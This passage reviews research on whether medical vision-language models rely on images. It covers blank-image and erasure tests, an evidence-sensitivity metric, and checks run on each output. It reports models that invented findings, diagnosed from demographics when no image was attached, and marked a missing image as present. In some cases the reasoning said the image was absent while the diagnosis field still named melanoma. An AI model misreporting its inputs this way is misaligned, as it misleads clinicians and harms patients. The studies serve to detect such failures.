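In *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out memorised questions. They generated 33,870 multiple-choice questions from private radiology reports of 2,509 cancer patients, so no model could have seen the questions in training. Some came from a fixed list of findings, and a language model wrote the others from the reports. The researchers also tested three of their five models with blank images.

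Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, 81% on the report-based questions about brain MRI, and scored the same with blank images. On the fixed-list questions about lung CT, it scored 56% with the scans and 73% without them. But without the scans, MedGemma-27B fell from 64.5% to 35.5% on the report-based questions about liver CT, and GPT-5.2 lost 12 to 16 points on liver MRI. Keeping questions private prevents a model from remembering the answers, but it can still infer them from the wording.

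A difference that is not statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. Liu and colleagues therefore decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points as not meaningful, and tested whether each difference was within that margin. It was in 16 of 30 comparisons. But the blank drop is a net figure, like the visual reliance score. An accuracy of 81% with and without the scans could mean that the answers stayed the same, or that the scans corrected some answers and made as many others wrong.

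Another explanation is that the scans were too small to read. The models received up to 144 slices tiled into one picture, with each slice at most about 128 pixels wide. The researchers reply that MedGemma-27B gained 29 points from such pictures, so the pictures must have contained usable information about the liver. They also point out that the models recognised findings much better than they judged size or severity, as one would expect if low resolution were the only problem. This argument is weaker, because a model can guess from the wording that a finding is present, and the blank-image runs suggest that the models often did so.

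### Written reasoning as evidence

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning describes the image, a doctor may assume that the answer depended on the image. *Beyond Accuracy* tests this assumption with a measure called the hallucinated visual reasoning rate. A program looks for visual claims, which are statements that use words such as "visible", "left" or "irregular" and add something not in the question. The rate is the share of all responses that contain a visual claim but whose answer stays the same when another image replaces the real one.

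The rate was 38% for the original Qwen model, 40% for the text-trained version and 43% for the image-trained one. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary by the same researchers, misstates these figures as shares of the visual claims. Among the responses that contained visual claims, the answer stayed the same in 54.5%, 53.4% and 60.9% of cases. Among all responses, the figures were 51.8%, 50.0% and 60.2%. A description of the image therefore did not indicate that the answer depended on the image. The description may still have been accurate, since a model can describe an image correctly and take its answer from the text.

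In *Differentiating Ischemic From Nonischemic T-Wave Inversion Using a Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026), Cheng, Wang and colleagues nevertheless used written reasoning as evidence. Their model, ECG-R1, receives an ECG and clinical text, and judges whether an inverted T wave (part of the heartbeat's trace) is due to poor blood supply to the heart. Two cardiologists reviewed the model's reasoning in 100 cases, without knowing the true diagnosis or the model's answer, and found that it gave a sound basis for the diagnosis in 88% of them. The researchers concluded that the model based its decisions on valid clinical evidence.

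The review shows that the reasoning was plausible, but not that it produced the answer. Every ECG in the dataset had an inverted T wave, so the model could mention one correctly without using the image. The clinical text included cardiologists' impressions, which could supply further details. Training rewarded only the format and the final answer. The model was right in only 75% of all test cases. If the sample was typical, about 25 of the 100 answers were wrong, and at least 13 of those came with reasoning the cardiologists considered sound.

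Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out reliance on the text by comparing ECG-R1 with image-only models, which scored 60% to 62%. ECG-R1 may well have scored higher because the text helped, so the comparison cannot rule out reliance on the text. Running ECG-R1 with the text alone, or with another patient's ECG, would have tested this directly. The researchers acknowledge that their model could reach a right answer through plausible but flawed reasoning.

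Reasoning that contradicts the image is also hard to interpret. Shi and Tong (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, tested Qwen3-VL on 42 patients with bone tumours or similar lesions, using smartphone photographs of the scans on a monitor. One patient, a 15-year-old boy with a recent injury, had a bone cancer that had formed a mass about 13 centimetres long. When told to act as a radiologist, the model diagnosed a fracture. When also given textbook passages, it described the mass as swelling and bleeding in the bone marrow. Shi and Tong suggest that the history of injury had overridden the image.

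That is plausible, but the model may also have failed to make out the mass in a poor photograph and fallen back on the history. Every condition in the study used the same photographs, so the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Shi and Tong concede that the written reasoning alone cannot establish the mechanism. A better test would also use the original scans and repeat the case without the injury in the history.

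They did change the text in one way, by adding the textbook passages in half of the runs. With the radiologist instructions, correct first diagnoses fell from 12 to 6 when the passages were added. This is more direct evidence that text can change the answer than anything in the reasoning, but it depends on eight patients. The model got seven of them right only without the passages and one only with them. The reported p-value is 0.03, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives 0.07.

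### Everything in the image changes at once

If a swap changes the answers, the cause is hard to identify, because the swap replaces everything else in the image along with the evidence of disease. Even a classifier that only detects chest drains could get a good visual reliance score.

Matching the images more closely reduces this problem but does not remove it. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues nearly always used another X-ray of the same patient, but the view, the time it was taken and the tubes in the chest could still differ. With the report present, the model changed 4.30% of its answers when the two images had different labels for the finding and 4.81% when the labels were the same, so its answers were no more likely to change when the finding did. The researchers say that replacing a whole image measures sensitivity to the replacement, not whether the answer depends on the finding. Testing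 that requires editing only the finding, such as erasing a lesion and leaving the rest of the X-ray unchanged.

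## Erasing or adding a single finding in the image

One test is to edit an X-ray to remove the pneumothorax but leave the chest drain in place. A model that still reports a pneumothorax is probably relying on the drain. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made 628 such images in *RadEdit*. Real X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax are scarce, and the test set they started from had only 16.

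The researchers used an image generator with two masks, one for the region to change and one for the region to keep. Without the second mask, the generator tended to remove the drain along with the pneumothorax, because the two usually appear together in the X-rays it had learned from. A pneumothorax classifier that was 93.3% accurate on the original test set was only 17.9% accurate on the edited images, reporting a pneumothorax in about 82% of them even though it had been removed. The researchers also rebuilt the COVID-19 classifier of DeGrave and colleagues with other data. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5% when they removed the signs of the disease and left the marks of the source hospital.

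Bad edits could cause the same drop, so the researchers also tested classifiers with better training data on the images. The COVID-19 classifier scored about the same on both sets (74.4% and 76.0%). The pneumothorax classifier fell from 93.7% to 81.7%, either because it also relied partly on drains or because some edits left part of the pneumothorax visible.

Adding a finding is harder to control. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, added one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays and found that classifiers gave higher scores for other diseases too. In one model, an added lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts, but their image-editing model often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else. This happened in 35% to 50% of images for most findings and in 92% for fluid in the lungs, so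 some of the higher scores may have been correct.

In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) removed and inserted lung nodules in CT scans to test Sybil, a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer. Two board-certified radiologists could not reliably tell the removals from real healthy tissue (57% correct on 40 samples). Sybil often distinguished malignant from benign nodules, but it also reacted to artefacts with no clinical meaning, and its sensitivity to a nodule depended on the nodule's position in the lung.

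Local edits can also test a single answer. In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disturb the part of the image that corresponds to each phrase in a model's answer and then ask the model again. They note that a correct statement may hardly change if it describes a diffuse finding or the absence of a finding.

### Control edits

A model may change its answer in response to the edit itself rather than the loss of the finding. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Gurram, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, uses control edits to address this. The main test has 219 images in which experts had outlined a lesion: 83 from colonoscopy, 42 breast ultrasounds, 41 chest X-rays, 36 brain MRIs and 17 other CT or MRI images. A program called LaMa paints over the lesion with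 plausible tissue, and the model gets a question such as "Is there a polyp?" For the control edit, LaMa paints over an area of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and leaves the lesion untouched.

Each of the other versions rules out a different false explanation.

| Version of the image | Correct answer | False explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape painted over elsewhere | Lesion present | The model says "no" to any edited image |
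| Ring painted around the lesion | Lesion present | The model says "no" when the edit is close to the lesion's site |
| Lesion put back into the erased image | Lesion present | The model reacts to traces of the edit around the lesion |
| Unedited image without a lesion | Lesion absent | The model says "no" only when it detects an edit |
| Erasure and control edit by another program | As before | The model has learned the traces of one editing program |

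The first explanation can be correct. Gurram trained one model on erasures without control edits, then used TELEA, a program the model had not seen in training, to paint over healthy tissue in 125 images. The model classified 43.2% of the lesions as absent, although all were still there. Adding control edits to the training reduced this to 16.0%. With the full training recipe, which also included images with inserted lesions, the figure was 23.2%.

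Gurram reports the ring test for an early version of the trained model, several variants of it and the untrained model they came from, but not for the final version. Of the lesions it had found in the original images, the early version reported 7.7% as absent after a ring edit and 4.2% after an edit elsewhere. With TELEA, the figures were 20.3% and 12.6%, which met a warning threshold Gurram had set in advance. In a later comparison with the untrained model, the extra effect of editing near the lesion was estimated at only 1.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from −8.0 to 11.6, so a moderate effect remains possible.

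The early version's answers also varied with how much of the lesion remained in the image. It reported 86.7% of lesions as absent after full erasure, 19.6% when half the lesion remained, and 7.0% when Gurram put the original lesion back into the erased image. A model that only detected edits would not show this pattern.

### The Evidence Sensitivity Gap

Gurram's main measure is the Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG):

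ESG = P(denies or refers | lesion erased) − P(denies or refers | control edit)

A model "refers" when it passes the case to a person. If it denies or refers 50% of cases after the erasure and 15% after the control edit, its ESG is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. A perfect model scores 1. A model scores 0 if it always gives the same answer or reacts equally to both edits.

Gurram tested nine leading commercial models and several open ones. The table shows a selection. MedScope-4B is Gurram's own version of the open model Qwen3.5-4B, trained on erased and control images.

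| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | ESG | Claims an erased lesion | Claims a lesion in a healthy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 0.758 | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 0.470 | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 0.329 | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 0.306 | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 0.269 | 61.6% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 75.8% | 0.338 | 42.0% | 19.4% |
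| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 0.146 | 5.5% | 24.7% |

All nine commercial models detected most of the lesions that were present, but they also reported 41% to 62% of the erased ones as present. Gurram ran three of these models on 150 cases under six conditions, including a cautious prompt, worked examples, more reasoning and a plain prompt without tools, and they still reported 36.8% to 66.2% of the erased lesions as present.

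The comparison favours MedScope-4B, because LaMa erased the findings in both its training data and the main test. When Gurram re-edited 125 cases with other programs, MedScope-4B's ESG fell from 0.752 with LaMa to 0.664 with TELEA and 0.640 with Stable Diffusion, though it still scored higher than the three commercial models tested on those cases. The choice of program also affected the commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon still reported 32.8% of the lesions erased by LaMa but only 8.8% of those erased by TELEA, apparently because it recognised TELEA's smooth patches as edits.

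### Why abstaining more often is not the same as seeing better

Qwen2.5-VL-7B claimed fewer erased lesions than any other model, but only because it seldom reported a lesion. Referring more cases to a doctor can also reduce false claims by reducing claims overall. The model with an ESG of 0.35 claims a lesion in 50 of 100 erased images and 85 of 100 control images. If its developer adds a rule that refers a random 40% of these claims to a doctor, false claims fall from 50 to 30, but correct claims also fall from 85 to 51. The model then denies a lesion or refers the case for 70% of the erased images and 49% of the controls, so its ESG drops to 0.21.

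A scoring system can reward this. In Gurram's, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one usually loses 2, while a referral earns 0.5 if there is no lesion and loses 0.3 if there is one. The random rule gains 2.5 points on each of 20 erased images and loses 1.3 on each of 34 controls, so the total rises by 5.8 points (ignoring a bonus for marking the lesion's position). Referring every case scores an average of 0.11 on the main test, which is higher than the averages of four of the six open models.

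A sensible rule would refer doubtful cases instead of random ones. How much this can help depends on the information the rule receives. Suppose it receives only the model's confidence that a lesion is present, graded as low, medium or high.

| Confidence | Share of erased images | Share of control images |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% |
| High | 20% | 70% |

Referring the low-confidence cases gives an ESG of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Referring the medium ones as well gives 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Referring everything gives 1 − 1 = 0. No rule can exceed 0.50, because the best it can do is refer exactly those levels that are more common after an erasure. This maximum is called the total variation distance (TV) between the two columns. Gurram's abstention ceiling states it in general:

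ESG of any rule ≤ TV(S after erasure, S after control edit)

where S is everything the rule can see, such as the model's confidence, its answer or the output of other models. A rule that uses only S can choose a better trade-off between false claims and missed lesions, but it cannot separate cases that look the same in S.

Gurram also tried 270 rules on validation cases, requiring each to improve both the score and the ESG. Of the 128 rules that recombined stored outputs, 19 passed on one half of the cases, but none of those passed on the other half. The other 142 used new evidence, such as close-ups and a second model's answers, and none passed even on the first half. On lesions erased by TELEA, some of these 142 raised the score from 0.444 to as much as 0.686, but the ESG stayed between 0.55 and 0.61, compared with 0.60 without them. New evidence could have raised the ceiling, so the ceiling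 does not explain these failures, which show only that this particular evidence added little.

Further training did not reliably increase the ESG either. One attempt used the idea behind CORAL, in which Zafar and colleagues reward a model for changing its answer when a similar image replaces the original. Gurram's model already distinguished the two images so easily that the reward had almost no effect.

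### Whether the lesions were really gone

A model that reports an erased lesion is wrong only if the edit removed every sign of it. Two trainee physicians, one in internal medicine and one in radiology, each with a year of experience, examined 128 of the images without knowing which ones Gurram had edited. They could hardly tell edited images from unedited ones, but they still reported the finding in 35 of 64 readings (54.7%) of images from which it had been erased, above the 10% limit Gurram had set in advance.

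The readers also reported a finding in 23 of 64 readings of healthy images (36%), so not all of the 54.7% reflects signs that the edit left behind. The readers were inexperienced, and some questions asked only whether there was "an abnormality", and an image could still have one after its lesion was erased.

The readers' answers can be scored the same way as the models'. The readers failed to report the finding in 6 of 64 readings of control images (9.4%) and in 45.3% of readings of erased images. Their ESG was therefore 0.36, within the range of the commercial models. The comparison is rough, because colonoscopy made up a smaller share of the readers' images than of the main test. Still, two people who were looking at the images got a similar score, so an ESG of 0.3 or 0.4 is not enough to conclude that a model answered from the question alone.

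The commercial models' other results also suggest that they used the images to some extent. Gemini 4 Argon claimed lesions in 9.0% of healthy images and 41.1% of erased ones, but the rates should have been about the same if it had answered from the question alone. Together, the nine models claimed 82% of the erased lesions that most readings still found present and 26% of the ten that neither reader reported, so they may have responded to some of the same remaining signs as the readers. With only ten images, the 26% could be anywhere from 10% to 42%, and it missed the criterion Gurram had set for it.

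The evidence is firmer for colonoscopy, where polyps are compact and the surrounding tissue is easy to imitate. The readers reported a polyp in 3 of 12 readings of erased images and 2 of 12 readings of healthy ones. In the main test, the commercial models detected 96% of the original polyps but also reported 45% of the erased ones, while MedScope-4B reported 1% of the erased ones. However, the assumption that the polyps were gone rests on readings of only six erased images. Gurram is now running a larger study with board-certified radiologists and endoscopists.

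MedScope-4B's low rate of false claims is also hard to interpret outside colonoscopy. It was trained with every erased image labelled "absent", even if some signs of the disease remained, so it may have learned to ignore signs that a radiologist would consider.

### A trained model that missed every pneumothorax

MedScope-4B failed completely on one disease, pneumothorax. In a later test on images from other sources, it answered "no" with near certainty for all 48 X-rays that showed the condition. Its ESG for these patients was zero because it gave the same answer whatever the image showed. The main test had not revealed this failure.

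Gurram traced the failure to the training data. Only 54 of about 7,000 chest X-ray examples in the first stage of training mentioned pneumothorax, and the correct answer to 80% of them was "no". Only four images showed a pneumothorax. After the second stage, the model still detected 40% of the cases that Gurram could recover at full resolution, but after the third it detected none. Gurram's rule for choosing the final version did not catch this because the validation set contained no pneumothorax.

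With 300 patients from the same pneumothorax collection added to the third stage, the model found 27 of 100 cases in new patients. Adding them to all three stages raised this to 53, with 5 false alarms among 100 patients without a pneumothorax, and hardly changed the results on the main test. The repair is partial, and it was tested on patients from the same collection as the added training patients. Gurram also trained the repaired model only once, after seeing the failure. Even so, the improvement suggests that the original model missed cases because it had too few examples, rather than because erasure training prevents a model from learning the disease.

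### Findings invented to match a second image

A model's description of an image should also stay the same when the image has not changed. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a photograph of a patient, first alone and then with a chest X-ray.

The test paired each of 40 real X-rays, all compatible with a particular disease, with two generated photographs of the same fictional person. The matched photograph shows a sign of that disease, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox beside an X-ray that suggests viral pneumonia. The mismatched one shows something that looks similar but is unrelated to the disease, such as ordinary acne. Physicians approved the final images. The models had to describe the photograph and the X-ray separately, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared the description of the photograph with what the photograph showed.

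| Model | Invented signs, mismatched photo alone | Same photo with X-ray | Missed signs, matched photo alone | Same photo with X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

With the mismatched photographs, adding the X-ray led all three models to invent more signs of disease. The increase was larger than chance would explain for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but not for Gemini 4 Argon. The invented signs often fitted the X-ray. For example, GPT-6 Astra recognised pale-yellow nail polish when it saw only the photograph. When it also saw an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it described thickened, discoloured nails, a sign of a rare syndrome that also causes such fluid.

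Adding the X-ray to a matching photograph reduced the number of missed signs. The X-ray may have helped the models notice what was there, as a clinical history helps a radiologist. But a model that infers from the X-ray what the photograph ought to show would also do better on matched pairs and worse on mismatched ones. If the images in a test set always agree, this inference would look like an improvement.

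The study did not include a normal X-ray as a control, so part of the increase may come from adding any second medical image. The photographs were also synthetic, and a model rather than a clinician judged the descriptions. Flaws in the photographs or the judging could partly explain the high error rates for photographs alone, but they are less likely to explain the increase, because both conditions used the same photographs and judge.

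## Checking each output while the model is in use

A model can do well on swap tests and erasure tests and still ignore the next patient's image, because those tests average over past cases. An output check is an automatic test that runs on each answer before a clinician acts on it. Nobody knows the right answer at that point, so the check can use only the input, the model's answer and any extra model runs the hospital will pay for.

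Two rates show how well such a check works. The detection rate is the share of wrong or fabricated answers it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound answers it flags.

### Did the image arrive?

The simplest check needs no AI and happens before the model runs, when the hospital's software can confirm that the image file opens, is not blank, shows the right type of scan and belongs to the right patient. Hospitals usually store scans in the DICOM format, which records the patient's identity and the type of scan alongside the image. These entries can be wrong, so the check will not catch every scan filed under another patient's name.

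An image can go missing because the software fails to retrieve it, the patient's record arrives without the scan, or an AI agent passes on only a description of the patient. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a preprint, tested how Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respond when the image is missing. Each of the 11,700 requests asked for a diagnosis of "my" chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole and stated that one image was attached, though none was. In 12 of the 13 versions of the request, the user also gave an age (32 or 65), a sex and a race (white, Black or brown). Each model received every version 100 times for each type of image.

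The models had to fill in a form with seven fields, including whether an image was present, the main diagnosis (which they could leave empty), and their reasoning. The table shows GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for some of the patients and how many times it gave that diagnosis in 100 requests.

| Patient | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | Pneumonia (7) | Meningioma (1) | Benign mole (16) |
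| White man, 32 | Pneumothorax (54) | Multiple sclerosis (70) | Benign mole (47) |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis (77) | Neurosarcoidosis (34) | Benign mole (43) |
| White man, 65 | Chronic obstructive lung disease (41) | Glioma (63) | Melanoma (40) |
| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis (34) | Meningioma (61) | Seborrhoeic keratosis (47) |

Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, meningiomas and gliomas are brain tumours, and a seborrhoeic keratosis is a harmless growth. The description also affected whether GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis at all. For chest X-rays, it gave one for 64% of requests from Black users, 55% from white users and 34% from brown users.

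Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never gave a diagnosis, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave one for only 6 of its 36 combinations of patient and image. Claude always declined to diagnose the mole when the user gave no description, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 requests from a 65-year-old white man. For 32-year-old Black men, it diagnosed sarcoidosis in 43 of 100 chest X-rays. In one response, the diagnosis field read "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)".

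In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, the reasoning included a statement that the image was missing, yet the diagnosis field still named melanoma. A person who read only the reasoning would count these responses as refusals, but software that copies the diagnosis field into a patient's record would record a suspected melanoma. Auditors therefore have to check the field that the software uses.

The field for whether an image was present did not help. Vohra suggests leaving the diagnosis empty whenever the model reports that there is no image, but this rule would not have removed any diagnoses in this experiment, because none of the 11,700 responses reported a missing image and also gave a diagnosis. Claude marked the image as present in all 100 responses about the 65-year-old white man's mole. The rule would work if the software that sends the image filled in the field instead of the model.

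The changes with age and race may reflect true disease rates rather than prejudice. Melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so a model that had learned those rates would shift in the same direction. Vohra's experiment cannot separate the two explanations, though neither justifies a diagnosis without an image. The results also depend on the wording. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 requests from the 65-year-old white man, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed in a similar test. The figure of 62 out of 94 comes from a single combination of patient and image, and all three models are older than the commercial ones Gurram tested.

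Models can also give confident answers about blank images. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, the instructions allowed the model to abstain if it could not interpret the image. Its responses described the image as blank for 35 of 60 questions, but 29 of those 35 responses still gave a confident answer. A model's stated confidence may not help show whether it used the image either. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 with the real image to 95 with a blank image or no image.

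These studies do not measure how often hospital software loses an image, so the benefit of an arrival check is unknown. But the check requires no extra run of the model, and ordinary software can easily detect a missing or blank file.

### Does the model repeat itself?

Once the image has arrived, one way to look for unreliable answers is to ask the model the same question several times. Vision-language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When a model's uncertainty is high, its answers tend to vary.

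Semantic entropy measures this variation, treating answers with the same meaning as one. If p(i) is the share of answers in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(i) · log₁₀ p(i)

Suppose a model describes the same X-ray ten times and reports pneumonia seven times, fluid in the lungs twice and a normal X-ray once. The entropy is 0.108 + 0.140 + 0.100, or about 0.35. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 1 if all ten had different meanings.

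Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, put 706 questions about radiology images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 15 times each. They then withheld the answer if the entropy was above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. According to these figures, the filter caught 262 of its 341 wrong answers (77%) and withheld 110 of its 365 right ones (30%). For GPT-4.1, the detection rate was about 50% and the false alarm rate about 12%. (The paper gives GPT-4.1's accuracy after filtering as 63.8%, but its results for the two datasets imply 68.3%, which is the basis for these rates.)

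Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from filtering out the hard questions. Of the 334 that remained, 294 were only about the type of scan, the imaging plane or the organ. The benchmark had 125 questions about abnormalities. The filter kept 11 of GPT-4o's answers to these, and 4 were right. It kept 31 of GPT-4.1's answers, of which 3 were right and 28 were wrong but consistent enough to pass.

The method requires 15 answers and 210 comparisons between them. With GPT-4o, running these in parallel took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 3 for a single answer, and cost about $0.72.

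*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to whole radiology reports. The model writes one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the first report, and RadFlag flags the sentences with too little support. For a report generator called MedVersa, each sentence needed support from at least six of the ten.

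On 208 chest X-rays, RadFlag flagged 147 of MedVersa's 522 false sentences (28%) and 54 of its 906 true ones (6%). A sentence counted as false if it did not match the radiologist's report, so the 522 include ordinary misreadings as well as fabrications. GPT-4 also judged whether each sentence matched, and it agreed with clinicians on 84% of the sentences they checked. Generating the ten extra reports takes a lot of computation.

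Both methods did worse in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which tested them with four models on four datasets of reports and questions. RadFlag's AUROC for detecting false statements averaged 0.57 (range 0.40 to 0.74), and semantic entropy's averaged 0.58 (range 0.45 to 0.70), so neither did much better than guessing on average.

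Suppose a model uses the X-ray of the man with the small pneumothorax in each of ten runs and answers "no pneumothorax" every time. The entropy of its answers is zero. It would also be zero if the model had ignored the X-ray and given the same answer each time from the wording of the question. A rule that uses only entropy cannot distinguish these cases, which makes them a simple example of Gurram's abstention ceiling.

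In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that such cases can be very common. They asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in several wordings, then asked each question once without the image. On 732 questions about a Spanish collection, the radiology model LLaVA-Rad changed its answer between wordings only 1.5% of the time. In the other 98.5% of cases, it also gave the same answer without the image. It was still 82.6% accurate, because the right answer to about 81% of the questions was "yes".

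Training a model to give the same answer however a question is worded can make it less dependent on the image. Before such training, rewording changed MedGemma-4B's answers to 42.9% of 98 questions. After the most extensive version of the training, this fell to 4.1%, but the share of answers that stayed the same without the image rose from 55% to 81%.

The researchers recommend adding a run without the image to any consistency check. This requires only one extra run per question, but it can miss a weak influence of the image. Removing the images nearly always shifted LLaVA-Rad's probabilities for "yes" and "no", but seldom by enough to change the answer.

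### Does the answer depend on this image?

Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS) uses these shifts in probability. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, a preprint, ask a model a yes-or-no question with the patient's image, then repeat it four times: without an image, with a black image, with a noisy image and with a blurred one. For each repeat, they measure how far the balance between "yes" and "no" has moved:

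shift = log[p′ / (1 − p′)] − log[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of the model's original answer with the real image, p′ is the probability of the same answer with the altered input, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" with a probability of 0.90. If the probability is still 0.88 with a blank image, the shift in log-odds is only −0.20. This is a warning, because the model gives "yes" almost the same probability without the X-ray. If the probability falls to 0.30, the shift is −3.04, and most of the support for the answer came from the image. A "no" is harder to interpret because a blank image does not show a pneumothorax, so a model that reads images well might answer "no" to both the X-ray and the blank image.

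CAS combines nine measures based on the four repeats into one risk score. A simple regression weights the measures using questions with known answers, so a hospital would need some labelled cases to set CAS up.

Across seven models and three benchmarks, CAS had an average AUROC of 0.736 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.555 for semantic entropy. The main competing method was hallucination-aware calibration, from *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which adjusts a model's confidence using signs that the answer is not grounded in the image. The best version of this method reached 0.586. That score may understate the method's value, because its largest gains in the original study were on open-ended questions, which CAS cannot handle. CAS had the higher AUROC in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, but in seven of them the difference could be due to chance.

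According to the study's counts, a hospital that flagged the half of the answers with the highest CAS risk would catch about 75% of the wrong ones and flag about 42% of the right ones. If the hospital kept the error rate at 10% or less, it could accept an average of 50% of the answers using CAS, compared with 14% using semantic entropy.

Simpler uses of the same four repeats did much worse. Checking whether the answer stayed the same gave an AUROC of 0.538, and the probability of the answer with the altered inputs gave 0.577. The shift between "yes" and "no" gave 0.711 on its own. In the example, a probability of 0.88 with the blank image is therefore of little use until someone compares it with the 0.90.

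Part of the shift's success may come from the model's ordinary confidence. Confidence that starts at 0.999 can fall much further than confidence that starts at 0.60, so a large shift partly reflects how sure the model was of its answer when it had the real image. Comparing CAS with this starting confidence alone would show how much the four repeats add.

CAS also learns to detect wrong answers rather than ignored images, so it may give a low risk score to a right answer that the model got from the wording of the question. Answers in the highest-risk fifth stayed the same in 51% of the altered runs, and those in the lowest-risk fifth stayed the same in 61%.

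The method needs four extra runs per question and access to the model's probabilities. Wu and colleagues note that a black or blurred image can itself influence the answer.

### Checking one finding at a time

Some statements in a radiology report may depend on the image while others do not, so Zhou and colleagues test each finding separately. A second model locates the finding in the image, the software covers that region in black, and the model that wrote the report describes the image again. If the new description still includes the finding, the method treats it as unsupported by that region.

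In their comparison with RadFlag and semantic entropy, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.65 (range 0.50 to 0.77). It needs at least one extra run for each region it covers with a black box. It also has no equivalent of Gurram's control edits, so it can't rule out that a finding disappeared from the description because of the box itself.

Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, do not run the original model again. They trained a small separate model to draw a box around any organ or lesion that someone names. For each one in an answer, this model also looks for something that should be elsewhere, such as the right kidney if the answer mentions the left. The risk score is

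U = 1 − (s₁ − overlap · s₂)

where s₁ is the confidence in the first box, s₂ is the confidence in the second, and the overlap runs from 0 to 1. If the model draws both boxes in the same place, it is probably not recognising what it is looking for, so the risk goes up.

One answer in the study correctly mentioned a brain tumour. The model located it with a confidence of 0.839 and found nothing for the alternative, "a normal brain", so the risk was 1 − 0.839 = 0.161. Another answer wrongly mentioned a normal right kidney. The model drew a box for the kidney with a confidence of 0.536, but its box for "thoracic cavity" had a confidence of 0.954 and partly covered the same area, which raised the risk to 0.815.

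The detector caught 92% to 97% of false answers about MRI scans, depending on which of four models wrote them, and 90% to 94% of its alarms were correct. On CT scans, it caught only 60% to 63%, and 60% to 68% of its alarms were correct.

These figures would be lower in a hospital. The researchers had induced the false answers, which made up half of the test set. If the MRI cases were also evenly split between true and false answers, a detector that caught 95% of the false answers and was correct in 92% of its alarms must also have flagged about 8% of the true ones. If only one answer in 20 were false, fewer than 40% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Induced errors, such as a kidney on the wrong side, may also be easier to detect than the errors models make on their own.

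### Comparing a report with a separate classifier

A hospital can also compare the report with the output of an image classifier. The preprint *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) describes a four-step system that does this for chest X-rays and then corrects the report.

1. Language software splits the report into separate statements.
2. A classifier that receives only the X-ray decides which of 14 labels apply, such as pneumothorax or "No Finding", and marks a location for each.
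3. A language model writes a short program that compares the statements with the classifier's results.
4. Another language model rewrites the report, removing findings that the classifier does not support.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on reports that MedGemma-4B had written for 4,145 X-rays. The share of reported labels that were correct rose from 19.2% to 46.8%. The system took about 9 seconds and cost $0.006 per report, less than a hundredth of what Wienholt and colleagues paid to check one question.

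The system also removed real findings, which the average doesn't show. More than half of the correct labels in the test were "No Finding", and the system helped mainly with those. MedGemma described only 14.5% of the normal X-rays as normal, and the corrections raised this to 67.2%. When "No Finding" is excluded, the share of reported labels that were correct rose only from about 15% to 22%, and the share of real findings that the reports mentioned fell from about 46% to 34%. The system removed roughly 55% of the false findings and a quarter of the true ones.

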